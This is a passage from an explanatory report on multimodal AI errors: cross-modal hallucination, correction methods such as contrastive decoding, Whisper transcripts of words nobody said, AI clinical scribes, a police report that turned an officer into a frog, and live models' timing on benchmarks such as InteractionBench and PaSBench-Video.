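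Warning the models that a detail might be wrong helped only some of them. The share of false visual details that Qwen2.5-Omni caught rose from 16.0% to 40.8%, but its score for audio rose only from 0.6% to 1.0%. The researchers also asked the models to judge whether a description was true and explain why. OmniVinci rejected 86.8% of the false visual descriptions but accepted only 22.4% of the true ones.

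Nguyen and colleagues looked for any sign of the mismatch inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal numbers whether the question contained a false detail. Both versions of a question come with the same clip, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the video.

However, the probe might succeed by recognising odd wording. A classifier given only the words of the questions was right 73.4% of the time on sights and 71.4% on sounds, so the false details were partly detectable without the film. The researchers therefore removed the part of the internal numbers they could predict from the text and trained the probe again.

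For sights, seven of the models still gave 76.7–80.7%, a few points better than the words alone. For sounds, the same seven gave 65.0–69.5%, which is worse than the words alone but still well above the 50% that guessing would score. Some of that margin could come from wording that the correction didn't remove. The eighth model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, gave almost 100% from its second layer. That result is hard to interpret as perception when the clips are identical, and the researchers left the model out of some comparisons.

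Models may detect a false detail internally and still answer as if it were true. The evidence for this is therefore only just reasonable for sights and weak for sounds. Even a successful probe may have picked up a general sign that something in the question was implausible, rather than showing that the model had identified the shirt as the problem.

The researchers also used a similar probe to raise the scores of the two options that reject the question. Average accuracy across true and false questions rose from 38.0% to 53.0%, so the internal signal carries usable information. But seven of the eight models got worse at ordinary questions, and when the researchers limited that loss to three points, the gain shrank from 15.0 to 9.9 points. They had trained this probe on questions from the same benchmark, so it may have learned the telltale wording as well.

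Outside researchers can't probe Gemini 3.1 Pro because Google doesn't give them access to its internal numbers. The model's answers alone can't show whether it missed a false audio detail or detected it and answered anyway.

### Contrastive decoding

If a model contains the right information and doesn't use it, developers may be able to correct the answer without retraining the model. The best-known method is contrastive decoding, which runs the model twice, once with the full input and once with one sense masked. It then combines the scores that the two runs give to each possible next word:

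new score = (1 + a) × score with full input − a × score with one sense masked

The number *a* sets the strength of the correction, which has no effect when *a* is zero. If a word scores the same with and without a sense, the word doesn't depend on that sense, and the formula leaves its score unchanged. If a word scores lower when the sense is missing, the formula raises its score.

Here is an invented example for the muted dog, with *a* = 1. Someone asks the model whether it can hear barking, and it must answer "yes" or "no".

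| | "Yes" | "No" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full input | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Sound masked | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| New score, contrasting with sound masked | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Picture masked | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| New score, contrasting with picture masked | 3.5 | 1.5 |

With the full input, "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.5, so the model answers "yes". Masking the sound lowers "no" to 0.5 but leaves "yes" at 2.0, which shows that "yes" was not based on the sound. The corrected scores are 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 for "yes" and 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 for "no", so the answer changes to "no". The correction changes the answer only if its strength, *a*, is above 0.5, the value at which the two words tie.

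Masking the wrong sense makes the error worse. The false "yes" depends on the picture, so contrasting with a masked picture raises its score to 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5. The method also works only if the sound track affects the model. If the model treats a silent track just like a missing one, the two runs produce the same scores and the formula returns the original answer.

### MAD, CaRe and CAD

*MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to decide how much to rely on each sense. The method adds a prompt asking whether the question needs audio, video or both, and uses the probabilities of those three words as weights when combining four runs: one with both senses, one with audio only, one with video only, and one with neither.

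*CAD* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the formula so that the weights are easier to read. Suppose the model puts all the weight on audio for the barking question. At the strength Chung and colleagues chose, the scores from the sound-only run are multiplied by 3.5, those from the full run by 2, those from the picture-only run by 1, and those from the run with neither sense by −2.5. The negative weight penalises answers that come from the language prior.

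Mi, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, step in only when there is a conflict. Their method, CaRe, also asks the model which sense a question needs, and compares the answer from that sense alone with the answer from both. If the two disagree, CaRe shifts the model's internal numbers towards those of the single-sense run:

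new state = state with both senses + α × (state with one sense − state with both senses)

It does this in the last three layers and uses a larger α when the single-sense answer is more decisive. For the muted dog, CaRe would correct the model only if it answered no from the sound alone but yes from the sound and picture together.

Mi and colleagues justify this by noting that the single-sense run is often right when the full run is wrong. This happened for 52.9–74.4% of the wrong answers they examined on CMM and 31.9–46.2% on AVHBench. However, these are largely yes-or-no tests, where any change to a wrong answer makes it right. The figures don't measure how many right answers would also have changed.

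Deng and colleagues gave 800 CMM questions to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Combining the senses produced a wrong answer in 4.5% of cases where each sense alone led to the right one, and a right answer in 8.7% of cases where each alone led to a wrong one. A disagreement between the combined and single-sense runs can therefore mean that one sense is interfering with the other or that the two are helping each other.

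CAD, which extends MAD, is designed to distinguish these cases. It measures how far the runs disagree, then checks how relevant each sense is to the question and how decisively each run picks its answer. It shifts weight from the full run to the single-sense runs only if both checks support a correction. Its measure of disagreement shrinks when a question concerns only one sense, so it may leave MAD's weights unchanged for the barking question.

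Chung et al. and Mi et al. both published results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the same parts of CMM and AVHBench. The figures below are the share of questions answered correctly.

| Method and who tested it | CMM, visual dominance | CMM, audio dominance | AVHBench, invented sounds | AVHBench, invented sights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction (Chung and colleagues) | 64.5% | 72.3% | 73.0% | 80.7% |
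| MAD (Chung and colleagues) | 76.8% | 84.3% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| No correction (Mi and colleagues) | 69.3% | 71.8% | 67.6% | 74.1% |
| MAD (Mi and colleagues) | 69.5% | 75.5% | 79.0% | 85.0% |
| CaRe (Mi and colleagues) | 82.0% | 89.8% | 80.9% | 85.1% |

CaRe scores highest in every column, but its lead varies from 14.3 points over MAD to 0.1. On the visual-dominance questions, MAD added 12.3 points when its developers tested it but 0.2 when Mi and colleagues did. Even the uncorrected model's scores differ by up to 6.6 points between the two teams, so details of the set-up matter a great deal. The ranking will remain uncertain until someone outside these teams tests all the methods under the same conditions.

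Deng and colleagues report that CAD improved Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by 14.1 points on CMM and 8.0 on AVHBench. CaRe's overall gains in its own tests were 15.4 and 12.5 points, but these were measured against different runs of the uncorrected model. Deng and colleagues found that CAD helped OmniVinci less, adding 4.1 points on CMM and 6.9 on AVHBench.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. It is unclear how much the methods would help the larger closed models that most people use, which may make different mistakes. Even within one family, a larger model doesn't always score higher. In the tests by Mi and colleagues, the uncorrected 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 76.9% on CMM, while the 7-billion version scored 70.5%.

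The methods also have practical limits. MAD needs four runs for every token of the answer, which could be a serious drawback in a live conversation. CaRe and CAD need a list of possible answers, such as yes and no, to decide whether two runs conflict, but someone who asks a model to describe a video doesn't supply one. None of the methods can recover information that the encoder lost. If a real dog's bark is missing from the sound tokens, giving those tokens more weight won't restore it.

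### Training models to use the sound

Developers can also try to correct the bias in training. Kim and colleagues used a version of their AVHBench pipeline, without the human checks, to make 87,624 training questions from 10,327 other videos. They improved the connection between Video-LLaMA's audio encoder and its language model, then fine-tuned the model on these questions. Accuracy rose from 50.2% to 77.3% on questions testing for invented sounds, and from 50.1% to 83.9% on those testing for invented sights.

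Some of that gain probably came from learning the format, because the training questions looked like the test questions. On questions about whether the sound and picture matched, the score rose only from 50.0% to 55.6%. But the fine-tuned model also improved from 43.6% to 57.8% on a separate set of multiple-choice questions, so it learned something more general too.

Preference training uses pairs of answers instead of single correct ones. For a muted video of a dog, the preferred answer might be "I can't hear any barking" and the rejected one "The dog is barking loudly". Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. OmniDPO applies this to omni-modal models. It also uses pairs that vary the picture or sound, to strengthen the model's attention to both. Contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison, but OmniDPO makes it during training, so the finished model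 needs only one run to answer.

Selvakumar and colleagues recommend including clips with conflicting sights and sounds in training data, so that a model can't do well by guessing sounds from pictures. But a model trained on too many muted clips of barking dogs might start to deny hearing real barks, much as Qwen3-Omni rejected accurate questions about films. This tendency would raise its score on a benchmark made up only of muted clips.

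## Transcripts of words nobody said

Speech recognisers that generate text sometimes write whole sentences when nobody is speaking. This happens even though their task should be easier than describing a video, since they only have to write down what people say and have no picture to mislead them. In a cascaded voice system, the invented sentence then goes to the text model as if the user had said it.

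The best-studied example is Whisper, a free speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. It covers 99 languages, and developers still download its large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026).

### Why silence produces sentences

Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text, uses both the output of an audio encoder and the words it has already written, so it is a language model with sound as an extra input. When someone speaks clearly, the sound largely determines the next word. Silence, background hum and broken speech provide much less information, so the decoder relies mainly on its language prior, the word patterns it learned in training, and each plausible word it writes makes another more likely. The decoder also has no word for silence, so it can leave a gap blank only by stopping, which Zolkepli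 argues is what it does worst.

The invented text often sounds like the end of an online video, such as "Thank you for watching", probably because Whisper was trained partly on YouTube. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a list of the most common invented phrases, which developers can use to find and remove them. This can also remove real speech, because people do sometimes say "thank you".

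Whisper can also get stuck in a loop. Zolkepli tested it on clips of a sound repeated a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, the faster "turbo" version wrote the sound at least 18 times for each time it occurred.

### What word error rate leaves out

Developers usually compare recognisers by their word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

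If a patient says 1,000 words and the recogniser makes 20 errors, the error rate is 2%. Those errors could be 20 small slips, such as "a" for "the", or a single 20-word sentence about a drug nobody mentioned. If nobody speaks, the rate can't be calculated, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the correct transcript is empty in that case, so any text is invented.

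Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 speech recognisers. One transcribed "hungry action hippos fruit" as "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", an error rate of 75%. Another transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you.", an error rate of 100%. The error rates are fairly close, but human judges counted only "Thank you." as a hallucination, since the other transcript resembles the sound.

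A transcript with a low word error rate can still contain invented text. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) found it in transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. Speech researchers therefore often report the share of recordings with invented text separately. They tend to call this the hallucination rate, but it is unrelated to abstention.

### The 2023 tests of Whisper

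For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first large outside evaluation of Whisper. In spring 2023 they used it to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of 437 people, nearly 40 hours in all. The speakers were answering an interviewer's questions or retelling stories such as Cinderella. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

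The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice, then hand-checked the transcripts that changed between runs and contained more words than the person had said. Whisper had invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%, rounded to about 1% in the paper's summary. The true figure was probably higher, because this method misses any invention that came out the same both times. The recordings averaged ten seconds, so at this rate an hour of them would include about five with invented text.

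Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health problems, and 8% imitated an authority, for example by directing the reader to a website. Some passages fell into more than one group. In one recording, the speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed that sentence correctly, then added another that mentioned a "blood-soaked stroller".

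Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of people without it. The gap remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, gender and education. Pauses may explain part of the gap, since on average 41% of a recording of someone with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for someone without it. But among people with aphasia, the recordings for which Whisper invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% against 40.6%), so pauses probably don't explain the whole gap.

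When the researchers ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That conclusion was too strong, because they had selected the recordings for Whisper's failures and so would have left out any on which only the other services failed.

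### Newer recognisers

Barański and colleagues later found that other companies' models also invent text. They ran four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on recordings of companies' earnings calls, then selected 3,611 clips from those on which the models disagreed most. Paid annotators marked any words that had no counterpart in the audio. All seven models invented text, at rates ranging from 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips. The researchers deliberately chose difficult audio, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

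On average, ten stock phrases made up 55% of a model's inventions. "You", "thank you" and "okay" were among the most common. But GPT-4o mini, which the researchers used as a judge, rated more than a quarter of inventions as severe even for the models with the mildest errors.

The type of audio makes a large difference. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 clips of sounds such as wind and machine hum, some with speech too faint to make out. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) instead reports results on ordinary speech benchmarks.

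| Recogniser | Audio | Share with invented text | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v3 | Silent rooms | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper large-v3 | Music | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper large-v3 | Other sounds without speech | 89.9% | Zolkepli |
| Fun-ASR | Noise or very faint speech | 29.3% | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-ASR | Noise or very faint speech | 25.2% | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | English speech | 0.014% | *NIM4-ASR* |
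| Qwen3-Omni | English speech | 0.007% | *NIM4-ASR* |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech that mixes languages | 1.778% | *NIM4-ASR* |

Qwen3-ASR invented text for about one in 7,000 samples of English speech and one in four clips of noise. These figures come from two teams that may have used different versions of the model and different definitions of invented text, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

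Speech benchmarks hide the problem partly because their makers cut the recordings to the parts where people talk. Zolkepli searched several audio collections for clips where a recogniser either produced words when there was no detectable speech or repeated itself at length. The rate of such clips was 54.70% in AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube sound, and 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but is cut to the parts with speech.

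Even figures for the same model are hard to compare. Other researchers have reported hallucination rates of 40.3% and 86.88% for Whisper large-v3 on audio without speech. Zolkepli's figures are high partly because the tests left out a step in which Whisper retries doubtful passages. They would be higher still if a lone full stop counted as text, since Whisper would then have produced text for every silent clip.

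One version of Whisper, fine-tuned on Malay speech and on audio without speech, left out too much real speech. It produced words for only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, but it also recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It produced no text for 58.0% of the clips of repeated speech.

Zolkepli's remedy is to train on both noise with an empty transcript and synthetic speech that actually contains phrases such as "thank you for watching". The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. On real voice-free recordings that had already caused a recogniser to fail, the share for which it wrote words fell from 99.9% to 47.8%.

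The encoder's internal numbers often seem to indicate when speech is missing. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this. Adjusting those numbers reduced the rate at which large-v3 invented text for non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

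Commercial developers report progress too, but with less detail. OpenAI reported in *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) that a new transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in a test with noise and silence, and about 70% fewer than earlier GPT-4o-transcribe models. Together, these figures imply that the earlier GPT-4o-transcribe models produced about a third as many hallucinations as Whisper v2. The figures are only relative, so they don't show how often any of the models invented text.

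OpenAI released two further successors, GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe, in July 2026. A developer can give them a list of words to expect, such as the names of medicines. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advises developers to check that the transcript doesn't include listed words that nobody said.

Word error rates are easier to find. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 3.31% for GPT-Transcribe. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* reports that the same company measured 2.6% for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe on recorded audio. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), lists hallucinations as a possible limitation but gives no rate for them.

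### AI note-taking in clinics

An AI scribe drafts a doctor's note from the audio of a medical visit. Usually, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a language model turns it into the note, so either can introduce an error.

In a study by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from experiments with AI-written notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47% of the sentences contained hallucinations and that the omission rate was 3.45%. The clinicians considered 44% of the hallucinations, or about 84 sentences, significant, meaning that they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

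Omissions seem to be the more common error elsewhere too. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found omissions in all of them.

Evidence from real visits is weaker, because it often depends on doctors checking their own notes. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, such checks found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent. In another pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes but assessed only 356 of them. A doctor who checks a note from memory can easily miss a symptom that the scribe left out and the doctor forgot. *Beyond human ears* cites hallucination rates of around 1–3%, but notes that definitions vary, with some studies counting only false statements and others including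 omissions.

AI scribes can also copy an interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors, half in relaying what the patient said and half in relaying what the clinician said. One scribe copied eight of the patient errors and three of the clinician errors into the note. Another copied all ten patient errors and two clinician errors. The scribes may have copied fewer clinician errors because they could also use the clinician's original words.

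Adding a camera may reduce an AI scribe's omissions, but it doesn't prevent false entries. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video and sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, omitting 10 and recording 36 incorrectly. In one case it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

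### The officer who turned into a frog

In December 2025, the Utah television station FOX 13 News reported in *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that AI software had described a Heber City police officer turning into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the software had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* repeated the account in January 2026 and credited FOX 13.

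*Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (The Park Record, 2025) gives an earlier and rather different version of the story. In it, police chief Parker Sever told the city council about the frog in late October. He had heard about it from his son-in-law, who worked for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city, and he thought the film was something like *Harry Potter*. Either there were two very similar incidents or one account has the city, date and film wrong. Axios relied on FOX 13, so its article doesn't settle the matter. In both versions, dialogue from a film ended up in a police report.

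It is also unclear which software was responsible. Heber City tested both Draft One, which uses only the sound from a body camera, and Code Four, which also uses the video. Draft One would have had no images of a television, while Code Four might have had them and failed to use them.

The department kept using AI for its reports. In May 2026, Sever told KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) that a report that once took an hour could now take about ten minutes, with officers reviewing the drafts. The Utah Legislature's bill *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a disclaimer on police reports written wholly or partly with generative AI.

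### What a reader can detect

The frog came from words that were in the recording, but the software mistakenly treated the film as part of the incident. This error differs from both Whisper's inventions and cross-modal hallucination. Another error is to transcribe real words but attribute them to the wrong speaker.

| Fault | Example | What a reader of the transcript could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
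| Invented words | "Thank you for watching" appears during a pause in a medical visit | Words that don't fit the conversation, but not a plausible sentence |
| Wrong speaker | A man says "I stopped taking my tablets" and the transcript gives the line to his wife, the patient | A contradiction, such as a doctor seeming to describe their own symptoms |
| Background sound treated as part of the event | "Drop the gun!" on television becomes something said at the scene | Often a separate conversation running through a full transcript |

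Word error rate does not count the last two faults if all the words are right. Attributing words to the wrong speaker is a particular risk in group conversations. Google supports speaker labels for up to three people in recorded audio and calls its support for larger groups experimental. OpenAI directs developers who need speaker labels to a separate model.

Background sound becomes much harder to spot once a language model turns the transcript into a report. A few lines of film dialogue might look odd in a transcript, but a summary can blend them into the rest of the events. Officers noticed the frog because it was absurd, but if the film had been a crime drama, the report might have seemed ordinary.

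Invented text is hard to find from the transcript alone, at least for language models. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested how well models identify hallucinations in Whisper's transcripts, using F1, a score that combines the share of hallucinations they found with the share of their flags that were correct. The best set-up scored 58.7% when the model also had an accurate transcript for comparison, and 32.8% without one. A person who was in the room might do better if they check the transcript.

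Anyone else will usually need the recording. Draft One doesn't keep its original draft, according to The Park Record, so a defence lawyer who doubts a police report can't use the draft to see what the officer changed and has to go back to the body-camera footage.

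## Answering while still listening and watching

A doctor or police officer can check an AI-written draft before anyone relies on it, but in a live conversation the user hears the answer as the model produces it. The scene can also change while the model is speaking, so the answer has to be well timed as well as accurate. For example, a model asked to say when water boils is little help if it speaks a minute early or late.

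### How GPT-Live runs a conversation

ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, the main predecessor of GPT-Live, waited for silence, treated it as the end of the user's turn, and then replied. OpenAI explains that the model could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn, so it sometimes interrupted people who were still thinking.

GPT-Live is a full-duplex model, which means it receives sound continuously. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool such as web search. Suppose a cook says, "I've got two eggs and some, um..." A turn-based model may treat the pause as the end of the request and suggest an omelette. GPT-Live can stay silent or say "mhmm", and it can stop if the cook talks over its reply.

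OpenAI hasn't published how the model makes these choices, but developers of other live models have disclosed more about how theirs do. *OmniPro* (2026) describes some models that produce a special token for "stay silent" or "respond", and others that reply when an outside signal, such as a change of scene, crosses a set threshold.

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* argues that a full-duplex model doesn't need to guess whether someone has finished speaking. That goes a little too far, since the model still has to judge what a pause means. But it can revise that judgement a fraction of a second later, which a turn-based model can't do once it has started its turn. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that Speak, which makes a language tutor, saw almost 80% fewer interruptions than with earlier turn-based systems. This is one customer's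 early result in a product announcement, but interruptions are the right thing to measure.

Developers who build on GPT-Live can choose which stronger model it delegates harder requests to, such as GPT-6 Astra or a model from another company. In OpenAI's sample code, the developer's program sends the conversation so far to the stronger model and asks for an answer in two short spoken sentences. The program returns the answer to GPT-Live with an identifier for the original request, and GPT-Live can then say it aloud.

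### Which live products accept video

GPT-Live 1 can answer while still listening, but OpenAI's developer specification, *GPT-Live 1*, lists sound and text as inputs and marks images and video as unsupported. In the ChatGPT app, video and screen sharing were still features of the older Advanced mode in late September, according to The News International's *OpenAI brings plugin to live voice to work in ChatGPT* (2026). The newer GPT-Live-1.1 is also a full-duplex voice model, according to 自由時報, but it is unclear whether it accepts video.

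Google's live models have accepted video for longer. The March model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Google DeepMind, 2026) says that the model processes sound, image, video and text inputs as continuous streams. The Gemini Live app offered camera and screen sharing in July. *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (Li, 2026) reported that Google moved the app to that model in September, so camera sharing presumably now runs on it.

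### Speaking before the evidence arrives

Suppose someone watching a recipe video asks how many seasonings the dish needs. Two have appeared so far, so the model answers "two", and then the video shows a third. *PACE* (2026) uses an example like this to illustrate a failure specific to live video, in which the model answers when it should have waited. The answer fits everything the model has received, and asking again straight away would produce the same answer, so the mistake can't be detected from the answer itself.

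This seems to be a common reason for speaking at the wrong time. *PACE* cites a result from the benchmark *IPIBench* (2026), in which Gemini 3 Pro had to speak up when a particular event occurred. Of the times it spoke up wrongly, 92.7% came before the event had finished. This figure covers only the model's mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the model spoke too early.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, scored what a system says, when it says it, and whether it otherwise stays quiet. They used 812 videos and 1,060 tasks, such as "Tell me when the water boils." Annotators marked the earliest moment at which each answer became possible. The two scores for behaviour work like this:

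timing score = average of (1 − delay in seconds ÷ 5) over all events

silence score = 1 − (unneeded replies ÷ number of events)

Neither score can fall below zero. If the water boils one minute into the video and the system says so two seconds later, it gets 1 − 2/5, or 60%, for timing. If it also announced boiling at 40 seconds, when the water was only simmering, its silence score is 1 − 1/1 = 0. The silence score is therefore harsh on tasks with a single event, because one unneeded remark reduces it to zero.

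Ordinary models don't decide on their own when to speak, so the researchers prompted them once a second to choose whether to speak. Other systems had their own way of deciding.

| System | How it decides when to speak | Timing score | Silence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OV2 | The test asks it every second | 81.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | The test asks it every second | 77.8 | 10.9 |
| JoyAI-VL | Its own controller | 66.8 | 29.2 |
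| OneStreamer-4B | Its own built-in method | 57.2 | 37.9 |

Systems with good timing mostly achieved it by speaking often. In one task, a traffic light turned green four times. Qwen3-VL-8B spoke 104 times. It caught all four changes, but five of its remarks came too early and 95 were repetitions. JoyAI-VL spoke three times and missed three of the four changes.

Some of this chatter comes from the test set-up. The researchers prompted each polled model afresh every second, with no record of its own earlier replies. Including that record raised the silence scores of all six open models tested this way, though three did worse overall.

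However, forgetfulness can't explain everything. The test includes 69 videos in which the requested event never happens, and JoyAI-VL, which has its own memory, spoke during 89.9% of them. Song and colleagues also created 53 tests that paired real events with moments that looked similar. A system passed only if it responded to the real event and stayed silent at the lookalikes. The best open model, LLaVA-OV2, passed 26.4%.

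Cutting replies indiscriminately doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers deleted replies at random, the silence score improved but the systems missed more events. When they deleted only the unneeded replies, the silence score rose to 100 and timing stayed the same. The systems had usually produced a timely reply, but they couldn't separate it from the unneeded ones.

Human volunteers who responded during live playback did better, though not perfectly. They scored 74.7 for silence and 53.6 overall; the overall score also counts the content of the answers. Every system with a higher overall score either received the whole video in advance or took about half a minute to make each decision.

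Newer methods are improving on other tests. In November, *SimplePro* (2026) reached 54.8% on a StreamingBench task that requires the right response within two seconds, without training on the task. That is 13.6 points more than the earlier SyncPro-RL.

Ordinary video benchmarks are a poor guide to how models perform on live video. Song and colleagues gave eight set-ups the same tasks twice, once live and once with the finished video. The correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.18 for content, 0.06 for timing and −0.08 for silence, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Eight is a small sample, but developers can't assume that a model that answers well about a recording will behave well on a live feed.

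### A cook asks whether the gas is off

An answer can also come too late. The timeline below is an invented example with a realistic delay. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 2.98 seconds to respond at its "high" thinking setting, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*. In the example, the model receives one frame per second and answers from the frames and audio it had received when the cook finished speaking.

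| Seconds | In the kitchen | In the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | The knob points to "off" | A frame arrives |
| 0.2 | The cook starts to ask, "Is the gas off?" | The sound arrives |
| 1.0 | The cook finishes the question | A frame shows the knob at "off", and the model starts on its answer |
| 2.4 | The cook's sleeve turns the knob, and unlit gas escapes | No frame arrives |
| 3.0 | Gas is still escaping | A frame shows the turned knob, but the model doesn't use it |
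| 4.0 | The cook is leaving the room | The model says, "Yes, it's off" |

The model read the frame from 1.0 seconds correctly, and someone checking the answer against that frame would mark it right. But by the time the cook heard the answer, it had been false for 1.6 seconds. Someone who sends a photo to a text chatbot knows that the answer is about the photo, but people using a live camera will reasonably take "it's off" to mean that it's off now.

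A faster model would not solve this problem on its own. At the "minimal" setting, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live responded in 0.96 seconds, so the cook would have heard "Yes, it's off" at about 2.0 seconds, when it was still true. The sleeve would have caught the knob 0.4 seconds later. To protect the cook, the model would have to keep watching after it answered and correct itself without being asked.

Song and colleagues' main test pauses the video while a system decides what to do. When they replayed the results with the real delays, timing scores fell by up to 41.5 points for models they reached over the internet, and by at most 7.6 points for models fast enough to keep up. Delegating to a stronger model could make answers even more out of date, because the conversation may move on while that model is working.

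### Who is speaking, and whose turn it is

A kitchen may also contain a radio, a child and a second cook. If a voice on the radio says "turn it up" and a live model attributes the words to the cook it is helping, it may give the wrong advice before anyone can see a transcript.

*SocialOmni* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on clips of conversations averaging 25 seconds. Its 2,000 questions asked who was speaking at a marked moment and what the person said. Each question had four options, including the right words attributed to the wrong person, so guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-Omni scored 74.7% but OmniVinci scored only 29.8%, although both received picture and sound.

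GPT-4o scored 35.1%, but it received a transcript and still frames instead of the sound. The four Gemini models scored 33.7–48.1% without sound, because the researchers' connection to the models didn't carry audio. Those scores are very weak evidence of how Gemini performs when it can hear.

In another 200 items, a conversation stopped at a chosen moment and the model had to judge whether a particular person should start talking. The right answer was yes in 128 cases, so always answering yes would score 64%. The best model, VITA-1.5, scored 65.5%. Answering yes after half a second of silence, the kind of simple rule that full-duplex models are meant to replace, scored 63.5%.

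VITA-1.5 got its score by speaking often. It took 88% of the chances to speak, but was wrong in at least 54 of the 72 cases where the person should have stayed quiet. GPT-4o took only 30% of its chances. When a model correctly chose to speak, it also had to write the next line, which three AI judges scored out of 100. GPT-4o averaged 76.5 and VITA-1.5 averaged 49.9. If missed chances count as zero, however, VITA-1.5 scores higher, with 44.1 to GPT-4o's 23.3.

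These models are fairly old, and each item tests a single moment and doesn't measure delay. The results show how weak turn-taking was in models not built to be full-duplex, so they don't show how well GPT-Live does. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, one of its earlier voice models, on Full Duplex Bench, which tests pauses, interruptions and similar behaviour.

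### Warnings that don't come in time

A model meant to warn people has to speak up on its own, because nobody asks a question before most accidents. In *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 481 videos that lead up to an accident and 259 in which nothing goes wrong. In one accident video, a baby starts climbing the rail of a crib about eight seconds before falling. In another, a car brakes 1.5 seconds before a cyclist is hit.

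For each accident, annotators marked when the danger first became visible. A model's first warning had to come after that point and at least one second before the accident. It also had to name the right danger.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. It gave some warning at least a second before the accident in 93.6% of the dangerous videos. But its first warning came at the right time in only 30.8% of them, and was both well timed and about the right danger in only 20.0%. Most of its mistimed first warnings came before there was any danger to see. Models that warned more readily mostly gave premature warnings where others gave none, and no model timed its first warning correctly in more than about 31% of the videos.

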